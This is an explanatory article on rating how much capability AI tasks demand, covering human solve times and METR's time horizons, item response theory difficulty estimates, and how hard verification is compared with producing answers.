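# Measuring how much capability a task demands: solve time, item difficulty and the weakest model that succeeds

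## What it means for a task to demand capability

The capability demand of a task is how capable a system must be to do that task at a stated rate of success. People who evaluate AI models want to know it largely so that they can predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't tried. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the University of Cambridge and a British government department, compares a task's demand to the height of a high-jump bar. An athlete who can jump two metres will clear lower bars and fail at three metres, so a coach who knows the athlete's ability and the bar's height can predict a jump that nobody has tried yet. The coach can predict very little from an average, such as "cleared 85% of attempts", without knowing how high the bars were, and most benchmark scores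 for AI models are averages of this kind.

The prediction matters a lot when one model checks another's work. The solver (papers often say "generator") is the model or person that produces an answer, and the verifier is the model or person that judges, without an answer key, whether the answer is correct. A weak verifier costs less to run, and an operator may trust an older, simpler model that it has studied for a year more than the newest one. But the operator can use a weak verifier only on tasks where its verdicts are reliable. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Variation in Verification* that the usual solution is to use a strong, typically closed frontier model every time, and they warn that this can waste computing power where a simpler model would do. The opposite mistake is to keep using a weak verifier on tasks that are too hard for it, where it starts to reject correct work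 or accept wrong work.

The operator wants a number for each task that predicts whether the system will succeed at it. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system whose failures follow identifiable task demands is easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails erratically. If failures are predictable, the operator can hand off the affected tasks or add guardrails; otherwise, the operator must either have people review everything, which cancels most of the saving, or accept a risk that nobody can estimate.

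### A demand needs a standard

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, points out that difficulty makes no sense until someone sets a threshold for acceptable performance. For example, how hard it is to translate a page into Spanish depends on how good the Spanish has to be. He defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing the task, including the steps spent trying and verifying candidate methods. This differs from computational complexity, which for sorting would concern how many steps a method takes on a long list, rather than how hard the method is to come up with.

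The usual threshold for a solver is a 50% chance of success. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) graded the demands of test questions on scales from 0 to 5+, and defined a model's ability as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it has a 50% chance of success at level 4.3, a better chance at level 3 and a worse one at level 5. Real models therefore have no sharp cut-off, and any statement that a task "demands" a certain ability depends on a success rate, even if the rate isn't stated. A 50% threshold is sensible when the model has to produce an answer, but useless when it has to give a yes-or-no verdict, because a coin flip would be right as often.

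### Difficulty, length, cost and stakes

A "big job" can be hard, long, expensive or dangerous, and these are different properties. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, lists complexity, duration, cost, criticality, reversibility and verifiability as separate characteristics of a task. One of its examples of an irreversible act is deleting a database. This can take a single command, so even very modest models can do it, and the task demands little capability despite its high stakes. Stakes still matter when choosing a verifier, because they determine how reliable it has to be (whether it must catch 90% of errors or 99.9%, for example). Which verifiers can be that reliable depends on how much capability the checking demands. Cost depends on who does the work as well as on the work itself, so it can vary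 widely for the same task.

Length is harder to separate from difficulty, because models fail longer tasks more often. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of an exercise of ten simple additions, marked correct only if every answer is right. It is harder to pass than a single addition but requires no more skill with numbers. They measure length on a separate scale, "Volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent human needs.

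*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) relates a solver's accuracy on each step to the length of task it can complete. Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. With $p = 0.99$, it has about a 90% chance of completing 10 steps, a 50% chance of completing 69 and a 37% chance of completing 100. With $p = 0.999$, it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps. This gain of less than one percentage point per step would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the number of steps the solver can complete half the time by about ten.

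They also tested this by giving models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of a set of common five-letter words, then one word per turn. The models only had to keep a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest were close to perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning. The formula overestimated performance because accuracy per turn fell during the run. Part of this fall came from the models' own earlier errors, which remained in their context. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reason before they answer, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A long, easy task therefore still demands reliability over many steps. A rating that does not separate this reliability from the difficulty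 of the hardest step may mislead someone who wants to know which models can complete the task.

### Producing an answer and checking one

Producing an answer means finding one, whereas checking means testing a candidate that someone else has found. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone with a verifier already has a solver of sorts, because they can propose candidates and test each one until something passes. The difference between the two tasks is the effort of that search. Whether a computer can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, the open problem of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

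Sudoku is the standard example of a task that is slow to do and trivial to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses it in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, but he also lists tasks that are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make a solution easier to check without making it easier to produce. An answer key makes the final answer to a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does nearly the same for a program. The definition of a verifier above rules out an answer key because checking with one may need hardly any capability.

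The number of correct answers a question has matters too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that anyone who can solve a question with exactly one correct answer can also check an answer to it, by solving it and comparing. This is not guaranteed when a question has many correct answers, because the solver needs only one and can pick a safe one, while the verifier has to judge whatever answer is given, including borderline cases. For example, if the prompt is "Name a Dutch soccer player", which Wei mentions, the solver can give one famous name, but the verifier may have to decide about an obscure left-back from the 1950s.

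Direct comparisons in language models suggest that checking work is usually easier than producing it. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three leading models of 2025 wrote proofs for olympiad-level mathematics problems and then graded their own proofs step by step, with human experts as the reference. On all but a few problems, the share of steps that a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a model that marked every step "correct" would agree with the experts on exactly the steps it had got right, making the two shares equal. To grade a larger share correctly, a model only has to catch more bad steps than it wrongly rejects good ones. On factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a robust advantage for checking, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training,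 and cites cases in which models seem to produce better than they check.

### Scoring solvers and verifiers

The basic measure of a solver is its pass rate, the share of its attempts at a task that succeed. Zhou, Xu and colleagues estimate it by sampling 64 answers per model and problem. When the true pass rate is 50%, an estimate from 64 answers still has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. They also average the pass rates of all their models on each problem and call the result the problem's difficulty, although a high value means the problem is easy.

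Describing a verifier's performance takes two numbers, because it can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. The correct-answer acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts (the true positive rate). The error-detection rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects (the true negative rate). Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide a complete failure to detect errors. If 99% of a solver's answers are correct, a verifier that approves everything is 99% accurate. Pandit and colleagues found weak verifiers drifting towards approving everything.

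Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates. A verifier that approves everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 50%. Balanced accuracy is the best single number for most purposes, but it doesn't show how far apart the two rates are. A verifier with rates of 95% and 45% scores 70%, the same as one with 70% on both. Pandit and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, which penalises imbalance and would give the first verifier about 61%.

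How much a verifier helps also depends on the share of incoming answers that are correct. For example, a verifier might accept 90% of correct answers and reject 80% of wrong ones. If 73% of the answers it receives are correct, about 92% of those it accepts will be correct. If only 27% are correct, that figure falls to about 62%.

For questions with a single correct answer, another simple baseline is a verifier that only solves the task again and compares answers. It accepts correct answers at a rate equal to its own pass rate. It rejects wrong answers unless it makes the same mistake, which is common only when there are few possible wrong answers. A verifier that accepts correct answers more often than this, without accepting more wrong ones, benefits from reading the candidate answer.

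### Three ratings and an invented example

Three ratings quantify how much capability a task demands. Solve time is how long a skilled human takes to complete the task. Item difficulty is estimated by fitting a statistical model to many AI models' successes and failures. In the basic versions, it equals the ability at which a solver has a 50% chance of success. The weakest solver is the lowest-ranked model in a fixed list that reaches a stated pass rate on the task.

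Solve time is the best known of these measures, through *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the solve time at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty in units of human time, though readers often mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone. A later METR note (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour.

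Prunty and colleagues treat demands as properties of the work itself, which change far more slowly than models do. Solve time comes close to being such a property because it doesn't depend on any model. Item difficulty and the weakest model that succeeds both depend on the results of particular models, so they may change when the set of models changes.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the ratings can diverge. Five models, M1 to M5, have abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on an arbitrary scale. Task A is short and easy. Task B is three hours of routine work. Task C takes a skilled human 20 minutes but requires one hard insight. The last five columns show the models' pass rates.

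| Task | Human time | M1 (−2) | M2 (−1) | M3 (0) | M4 (1) | M5 (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 minutes | .73 | .88 | .95 | .98 | .99 |
| B | 3 hours | .27 | .50 | .73 | .88 | .95 |
| C | 20 minutes | .05 | .12 | .27 | .50 | .73 |

Human solve time ranks the tasks A, C, B from least to most demanding, but the success rates of each of the five models rank them A, B, C. Task C takes people a ninth as long as Task B, yet M4 succeeds at B in 88% of attempts and at C in only half. Real response tables are much messier, but this example has no noise that could explain the difference: a more able model does better on every task, and the order of difficulty is the same for all five models.

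These pass rates measure only how often a model produces a correct answer, not how well it can check one. If Task C has a single correct answer, M3 could check a candidate solution by solving the task again and comparing answers, but it would then accept just 27% of correct answers. It might do far better by reading the candidate solution, if the insight is easy to follow once written down. Checking Task B, however, could take most of the three hours, because a verifier would have to retrace the work to find the one line with the mistake.

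## Human solve time

To measure solve time, researchers hire skilled people, give them the task and time them. The result depends on whom they hire, how much those people already know about the project and how the researchers handle failed attempts. METR has documented its choices in unusual detail.

### How METR times a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* uses about 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones come from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. A few come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, so METR wrote the other 66 tasks to take people only seconds. One example is choosing which of four files probably contains a password.

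For the HCAST tasks, METR hired contractors with an average of about five years' experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and weren't allowed to use AI tools. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Its own employees did the very short tasks, three or four times each, in a custom web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much when a task takes two seconds.

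METR then discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest. Suppose three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 240 minutes, and a fourth gives up after three hours. METR would drop the fourth attempt and take the cube root of 30 × 60 × 240, which is about 76 minutes. The ordinary average of the three successes is 110 minutes. METR prefers the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, with a few people taking far longer than the others. The geometric mean also predicts the models' results better. According to METR's note on the limitations of time horizons, ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

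People made 286 successful attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or about three and a half for each task that METR timed. The paper gives the total number of attempts as 558 in one place and about 460 in another, so the success rate was between 51% and 63%. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no usable time from a successful attempt, so its researchers estimated the time from informal test runs and similar tasks.

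For RE-Bench, METR fixed the working time at eight hours and told people to score as highly as they could. It then rated every task at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of the people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The pass mark therefore determines how difficult these tasks are, while the eight-hour rating only records the time limit.

A METR analysis from March 2026 estimates how noisy human solve times are by comparing people who succeeded at the same task. About 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. If the timing errors are independent, the geometric mean of four timings should fall within a factor of about 1.65 about 80% of the time.

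### Cheaper sources of human times

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real issues from open-source software projects, also has time ratings, but these are annotators' estimates. The annotators assigned each issue to one of four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The band from 15 minutes to an hour covers a fourfold range, and the ratings give no way to order the tasks within it. The estimates are also biased, since contractors timed by METR on some of the easiest issues took longer than the annotators had estimated, and the gap was smaller for harder issues. METR thinks this bias explains why the time horizons of 2024 models seemed to double about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks.

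Capture-the-flag contests, in which teams race to break into deliberately vulnerable systems, record how long the fastest team took to solve each challenge, called the first-solve time. These times come from people who were trying hard. But the fastest time on the same challenge falls as more teams enter. If contestants vary as much as METR's contractors do, the fastest of five solvers would need about two-fifths of the typical solver's time, and the fastest of 50 about a sixth. Teams can also split up the work, or leave a challenge untouched for hours while the clock runs.

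For most other kinds of work, task times aren't available. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* that neither O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, nor other public datasets report how long a single instance of a task takes. They instead ask a language model which of two tasks takes longer, then solve for durations that fit both these rankings and a normal working day. The resulting estimates may be good enough for their purpose, which is dividing up a working day, but rating how much capability a task demands requires timing people or asking them how long the task takes.

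### From times to a time horizon

METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, $p$, to the solve time, $t$. One way to write it is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when $p$ is 50% and about 1.39 when $p$ is 80%. The slope $b$ is how far the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. If $a = 6$ and $b = 1$, with $t$ in minutes, the log-odds reach 0 when $\log_2 t = 6$, so the 50% horizon is $2^6 = 64$ minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so $\log_2 t = 6 - \ln 4 \approx 4.61$ and the 80% horizon is about 24.5 minutes.

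METR's own version of the formula contains the 50% horizon, $h$, directly. The horizon at any success rate $p$ is

$$h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the slope per unit of the natural logarithm of time. With $h = 64$ and $\beta = 1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$, this gives 24.5 minutes again. The slope alone determines how far apart the two horizons are. If $a$ and $b$ were both half as large, the 50% horizon would still be 64 minutes, but the 80% horizon would drop to about 9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15, which implies a $\beta$ of about 1.

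Across all the tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. But those tasks take people from seconds to many hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate picking out a file name from writing code for a graphics processor. Within a narrow range, time predicts success much less well. METR reports that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate at this length is about 50%, which is a bad prediction for most of the individual tasks.

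Models also tend to do better or worse than expected on the same tasks, given how long those tasks take people. After METR subtracted the success rate expected from each task's length, the remaining differences had an average correlation of 0.40 between models. Human solve time therefore leaves out some of what makes a task hard across models.

Errors in solve times matter far more for rating one task than for METR's main purpose, measuring how quickly horizons grow. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so random two- or threefold errors hardly affect the trend. But a prediction about one task depends directly on that task's time. In the worked example, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 64-minute task. If a researcher wrongly estimates that this task takes 256 minutes, the formula gives the model a 12% chance.

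Because the curve has only two parameters, a model that does better on easy tasks can get a shorter 50% horizon. In the March 2026 analysis, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallow curve stays above 50% for longer. The formula also doesn't help an operator who needs 99% reliability. METR estimates in its limitations note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks at each length, with far less than 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

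### What skews the times

Humans, like models, succeed less often on longer tasks, and on many of the longest tasks fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. If METR calculated a time horizon for its contractors as it does for models, the result would be about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task.

METR thinks this figure is artificially low. Rein, one of the paper's authors, says in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that a success is much more informative than a failure. People fail because METR misjudged their expertise, because the infrastructure broke or because they got bored. The bonuses added to these failures, since a contractor could earn more by abandoning a hard task early and moving on to one they were more likely to complete.

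This is reasonable, but some people fail because the task is hard, and discarding their attempts makes hard tasks look short. Task C in the earlier example takes a skilled human 20 minutes and needs one hard insight. Suppose only one person in four has the insight, and the other three give up after two hours. METR's rule still gives 20 minutes. Survival analysis, a standard method in medical research for data like this, would treat each failure as evidence that the task takes that person more than two hours. Rein mentions it as an option but says it would need more attempts per task. According to METR's limitations note, it would increase the measured lengths.

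Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raises a related objection. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving an easy differential equation for people who know how. The second task seems harder, but solve times don't reflect this because they come only from people who can do the task. Rein replies that METR wants to leave expertise out. Many benchmarks already ask questions that few people can answer, and models do well on them while still failing at mundane jobs with many steps. He hopes that solve time is closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he calls this an open area. Solve time was therefore meant to measure something narrower than difficulty, and a short solve time doesn't show that a weak model can do the task.

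Familiarity with a project can change the time a task takes by more than a factor of ten. METR took five real issues from one of its own code repositories and compared the people who maintain the code with outside contractors, who took between 5 and 18 times as long. Three of the issues (counting one that METR split in two) took a maintainer five minutes each, and took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores on these three, out of 1, were 1.0, 0.45 and 0. The scores fall as the contractors' times rise, while the maintainers' identical times can't explain the differences, but three issues are far too few to prove anything. METR concludes only that the models' results fit the contractors' times better, so a horizon describes the work of a person with little context. A company that asks its own staff how long a job takes will get much shorter times than contractors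 would need, and would overestimate what a model can do if it compared those times with METR's horizons.

Solve time also doesn't distinguish tedious work from difficult work. In the example, every model does better on Task B, which is three hours of routine work, than on the 20-minute Task C, but METR's formula predicts the opposite whenever its slope is positive. METR does exclude the most obvious cases. It says that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. But this doesn't exclude long sequences of easy steps that one person has to do in order, and it doesn't remove overhead from the solve time. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.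 Across the recordings, people also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things a model may already know, such as how to set up port forwarding.

Human solve time doesn't capture some properties that make tasks harder for models. METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features each one had, such as a novel situation or a limited resource. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. None of these tasks scored above 8, while METR thinks writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

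### Too few long tasks

As models improve, METR needs longer tasks to measure them, but the longest tasks have the least reliable times. Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 update, increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of these 31 have times from human attempts. The other 26 have estimated times, and such estimates are off by more than a factor of four about a fifth of the time. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. In August 2026, METR's tracker still listed this suite as current, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

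Noise in the time estimates probably makes the best models' horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately those that someone overestimated. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this shortened the 50% horizon by roughly 25–40% with the standard curve, though METR warns that the true correction could be between 0 and 60%.

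The choice of tasks matters about as much. Without the 34 tasks that METR has made public, the same model's horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to the suite. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

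### Time and success outside software

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can demand different levels of capability in different fields. METR compared time horizons across domains in July 2025. According to its limitations note, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would then have a horizon of one to three minutes for clicking through a visual interface. An evaluator can fit a separate curve for each field if solve time still orders the tasks within it. In video understanding, however, METR found only a weak link between solve time and success. One likely reason is that a person has to watch an hour of footage to answer even an easy question about it.

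Human solve time can fail to predict model success within software too. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, which one would expect to track the hours each job takes. OpenAI found no correlation between price and success, and a METR researcher says he still doesn't know why.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested solve time on a much wider range of work. They took tasks from O\*NET and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote self-contained cases of each task, each about 150 words long. Five models from a set of 41 then answered each case in at most 700 words. A worker with experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without knowing that they came from AI. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.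 The same worker reported how long the case would take a person. The July 2026 version of the study covers more than 6,000 tasks, 12,078 cases and over 60,000 ratings.

Longer tasks had only slightly lower acceptance rates. A tenfold increase in length was associated with a fall of 0.27 in the log-odds of acceptance, or about 6.6 percentage points from the average rate of 60%. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope on METR's data and got a fall of 1.08. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons imply a fall of about 2.3 for that model alone, so the 1.08 figure probably pools weak and strong models, which flattens the curve.

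| Results | Fall in log-odds for a tenfold longer task | A 60% success rate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, all tasks | 0.27 | 53% |
| Mertens and colleagues, computing and mathematics | 0.29 | 53% |
| METR's data, re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 1.08 | 34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from METR's two horizons | 2.3 | 13% |

A time horizon means very little when the slope is this flat. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their models crosses 50% at roughly 100 hours and 80% at less than three seconds, while nearly all of their tasks take between six minutes and five days. A tiny improvement in the models would change both horizons greatly. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, though they also report that the length of tasks models can complete at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months.

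The slope is statistically significant in only 11 of the 22 job families. Some of the others have too little data. Farming, fishing and forestry, for example, has 175 ratings, and its slope could plausibly be anywhere from clearly negative to clearly positive. But healthcare practitioners have over 5,000 ratings and a slope of −0.06, which is close to flat. No family's 95% confidence interval comes close to −1.08.

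The flatness may be real. In Mertens and colleagues' model, an answer succeeds only if the solver completes a chain of critical steps without a fatal mistake, so the slope depends on how quickly the chain grows with task length. If METR's tasks have ten times as many critical steps when they are ten times as long, and the two sets of tasks are otherwise alike, a slope a quarter as steep means that the chain in the other set grows only about 1.8-fold over the same increase in length. This is plausible for much office work. A longer memo has more paragraphs, but a weak paragraph doesn't ruin the next one the way an early bug ruins a program.

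Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work may be the main reason their results differ from METR's, since METR's tasks are mostly programming and research with definite right answers. Their own results for computing and mathematics, the family closest to METR's tasks, make this less convincing, because the slope there is 0.29, about the same as the overall figure. The difference may have more to do with the format. METR's agents use tools and work through many steps, while every case in the Mertens data fits in a paragraph and every answer in a couple of pages. The data leave out jobs that require opening files or going back to a client for information, as well as tasks that GPT-4 classified as unsuitable for a language model.

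Errors in the reported durations could also flatten the slope. Nobody timed these tasks, and each case's duration comes from a single worker. Most workers gave the duration after reading the models' answers, but this seems not to matter, since the slope is almost the same (−0.26) with durations given beforehand. Mertens and colleagues also simulated adding random errors to the durations, starting from the steeper slope of −1.08. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached 5.5-fold, which they call implausibly large.

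But the simulation adds its errors to the durations that workers reported, as if these were correct. If the reports already contain errors, part of their spread is noise, and a smaller error is enough. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the reported durations are 0.5, 2.75 and 25 hours. By a rough calculation from these figures, the necessary median error is about 2.4-fold. This is plausible, since the estimates of METR's own researchers have a median error of about twofold.

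This explanation works only if the true durations vary much less than the workers reported, with 80% of the cases taking between about one and seven hours. That seems quite possible for cases of 150 words with answers of under 700 words. The average reported duration in computing and mathematics was 20 hours, and some workers may have been thinking of the whole job that a case was meant to represent.

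The ratings could flatten the slope further. The workers judge answers without an answer key, and they accept some bad answers and reject some good ones. Suppose they accept 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If the true success rate falls from 90% on short tasks to 40% on long ones, the acceptance rate falls only from 76% to 56%, and the drop in log-odds shrinks by about two-thirds. If mistakes are also harder to spot in longer work, the slope is even flatter. Mertens and colleagues expect noise in the evaluation to have little effect on their estimates, which is too optimistic for a curve fitted to yes-or-no verdicts. They find that the slope is no steeper when they count only ratings of 9, given to work better than an average worker's. This is some evidence that lenient workers aren't the whole explanation, although a worker who misses an error may well give the answer a 9.

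Timing people on a few hundred of these cases and planting known errors in some of the answers would show how much of the flatness comes from the measurements. Without such a test, the hours a worker reports for an office task are weak evidence of how capable a model must be to do it.

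## Item difficulty estimated from many models' results

Researchers estimate item difficulty from a response table, which has one row per model, one column per task and a success or failure in each cell. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for scoring exams, estimates from this table an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, on the same scale. The estimates do not use the time people need for a task.

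### From pass rates to difficulties

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model. It gives the chance of success as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the task's difficulty. Put another way, the log-odds of success equal $\theta - b$. They are 0, an even chance, when ability equals difficulty. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the task.

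The difficulties of the three invented tasks follow from the pass rates given earlier. M2 has an ability of −1 and succeeds at Task B half the time, so B's difficulty is −1. M4 has an ability of 1 and succeeds at Task C half the time, so C's difficulty is 1. No model has a 50% pass rate on Task A, but its difficulty can be calculated from any other pass rate. M1 succeeds at Task A 73% of the time, so its odds of success are 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.7 and its log-odds are about 1. A's difficulty is therefore about 1 below M1's ability of −2, which is −3. M3's pass rate of 95% gives the same answer, since its log-odds are about 3 and its ability is 0.

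The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, $a$, for each task:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The chance of success is still 50% when ability equals difficulty, but a higher $a$ makes it change faster as ability rises above or falls below that point. Suppose Task D has the same difficulty as Task C but a discrimination of 3 instead of 1. M3, M4 and M5 succeed at C in 27%, 50% and 73% of attempts, and at D in 5%, 50% and 95%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an item with a discrimination of 2.45 as excellent for telling slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones. Results on a task with a discrimination of 0 couldn't be used to estimate ability, because every model would have the same chance of success. Some versions add a third parameter for lucky guesses, which matters when the response is a yes-or-no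 verdict.

Discrimination also affects how much ability a task demands at success rates other than 50%. The ability needed for a success rate $p$ is

$$b + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a 95% success rate, Task C requires an ability of about 3.9 and Task D only about 2.0, although their difficulties are equal.

### Fitting the table

Unlike in the example, researchers in practice know neither the models' abilities nor the tasks' difficulties. Before estimating them, they have to decide how to record each model's result on each task, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fit the two-parameter model to METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. For METR's tasks, they record a success if at least half of a model's attempts succeed. This rule is simple, but it treats eight successes in 16 attempts the same as 16 in 16.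 Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGameEval*, keep the number of successes. They had 13 models attempt 84 programming and scene-editing tasks in the Roblox game engine, 16 times each, and their fit treats a model's attempts at a task as independent, with the same chance of success each time.

Repeated attempts are less informative than this assumes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of the model–task pairs in METR's data, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of pairs. That estimate uses a curve based only on human solve time, so part of the gap reflects real differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. But some models have a particular strength or weakness on a task that the model's overall ability and the task's difficulty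 don't capture. Nguyen and Fithian therefore add a correlation between attempts, so that many attempts by one model at one task count for less. If the correlation were 0.5, 16 attempts would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

The fitting software starts from rough guesses and adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until the observed table is as probable as possible. Errors in the abilities can cause errors in the difficulties, and vice versa. If the software overestimates the ability of a model that has attempted only a few tasks, that model's failures become improbable, and raising the difficulty of the tasks it failed improves the fit. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) gives this as a reason not to settle on single values too early. Its method keeps a range of plausible values for every model and task. It also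 uses a prior (an assumption, made before seeing any results, about which values are likely), which pulls poorly measured values towards zero.

The zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Krsteski and Meyer fix it by setting the average ability to zero. In the two-parameter model the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination changes no prediction. Turkel and colleagues fix both the zero and the unit by assuming that abilities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A difficulty of 1 therefore has no meaning outside the fit that produced it, which is why Liu and colleagues convert their scale into human time.

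A fit with one number for every model and at least one for every task will look good on the results used to produce it, so researchers hide some results and try to predict them. A common score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) hid all the results of some agents on SWE-bench Verified. An agent is a model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. They modelled an agent's ability as the sum of a model ability and a scaffold ability, so they could predict the results of a new combination whose parts they had already seen. The AUC was 0.930, compared with 0.852 for predictions from each task's average solve rate and 0.949 for a fit that included the hidden results.

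When choosing which cells to hide, Nguyen and Fithian hide whole families of similar tasks, because near-copies on both sides of the split would make the test too easy. Researchers can also check the table before fitting a model. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranks models and items by their overall success rates, then measures how well the individual results follow this order, as the one-parameter model implies they should. All the benchmarks it examined passed this check.

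### Why a plain average isn't enough

If every model attempts every task equally often, the one-parameter model ranks tasks in the same order as their average pass rates. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security tasks, every agent attempted every task four times. The fitted abilities rank the agents in the same order as their pass rates, so the fit adds only a common scale for agents and tasks.

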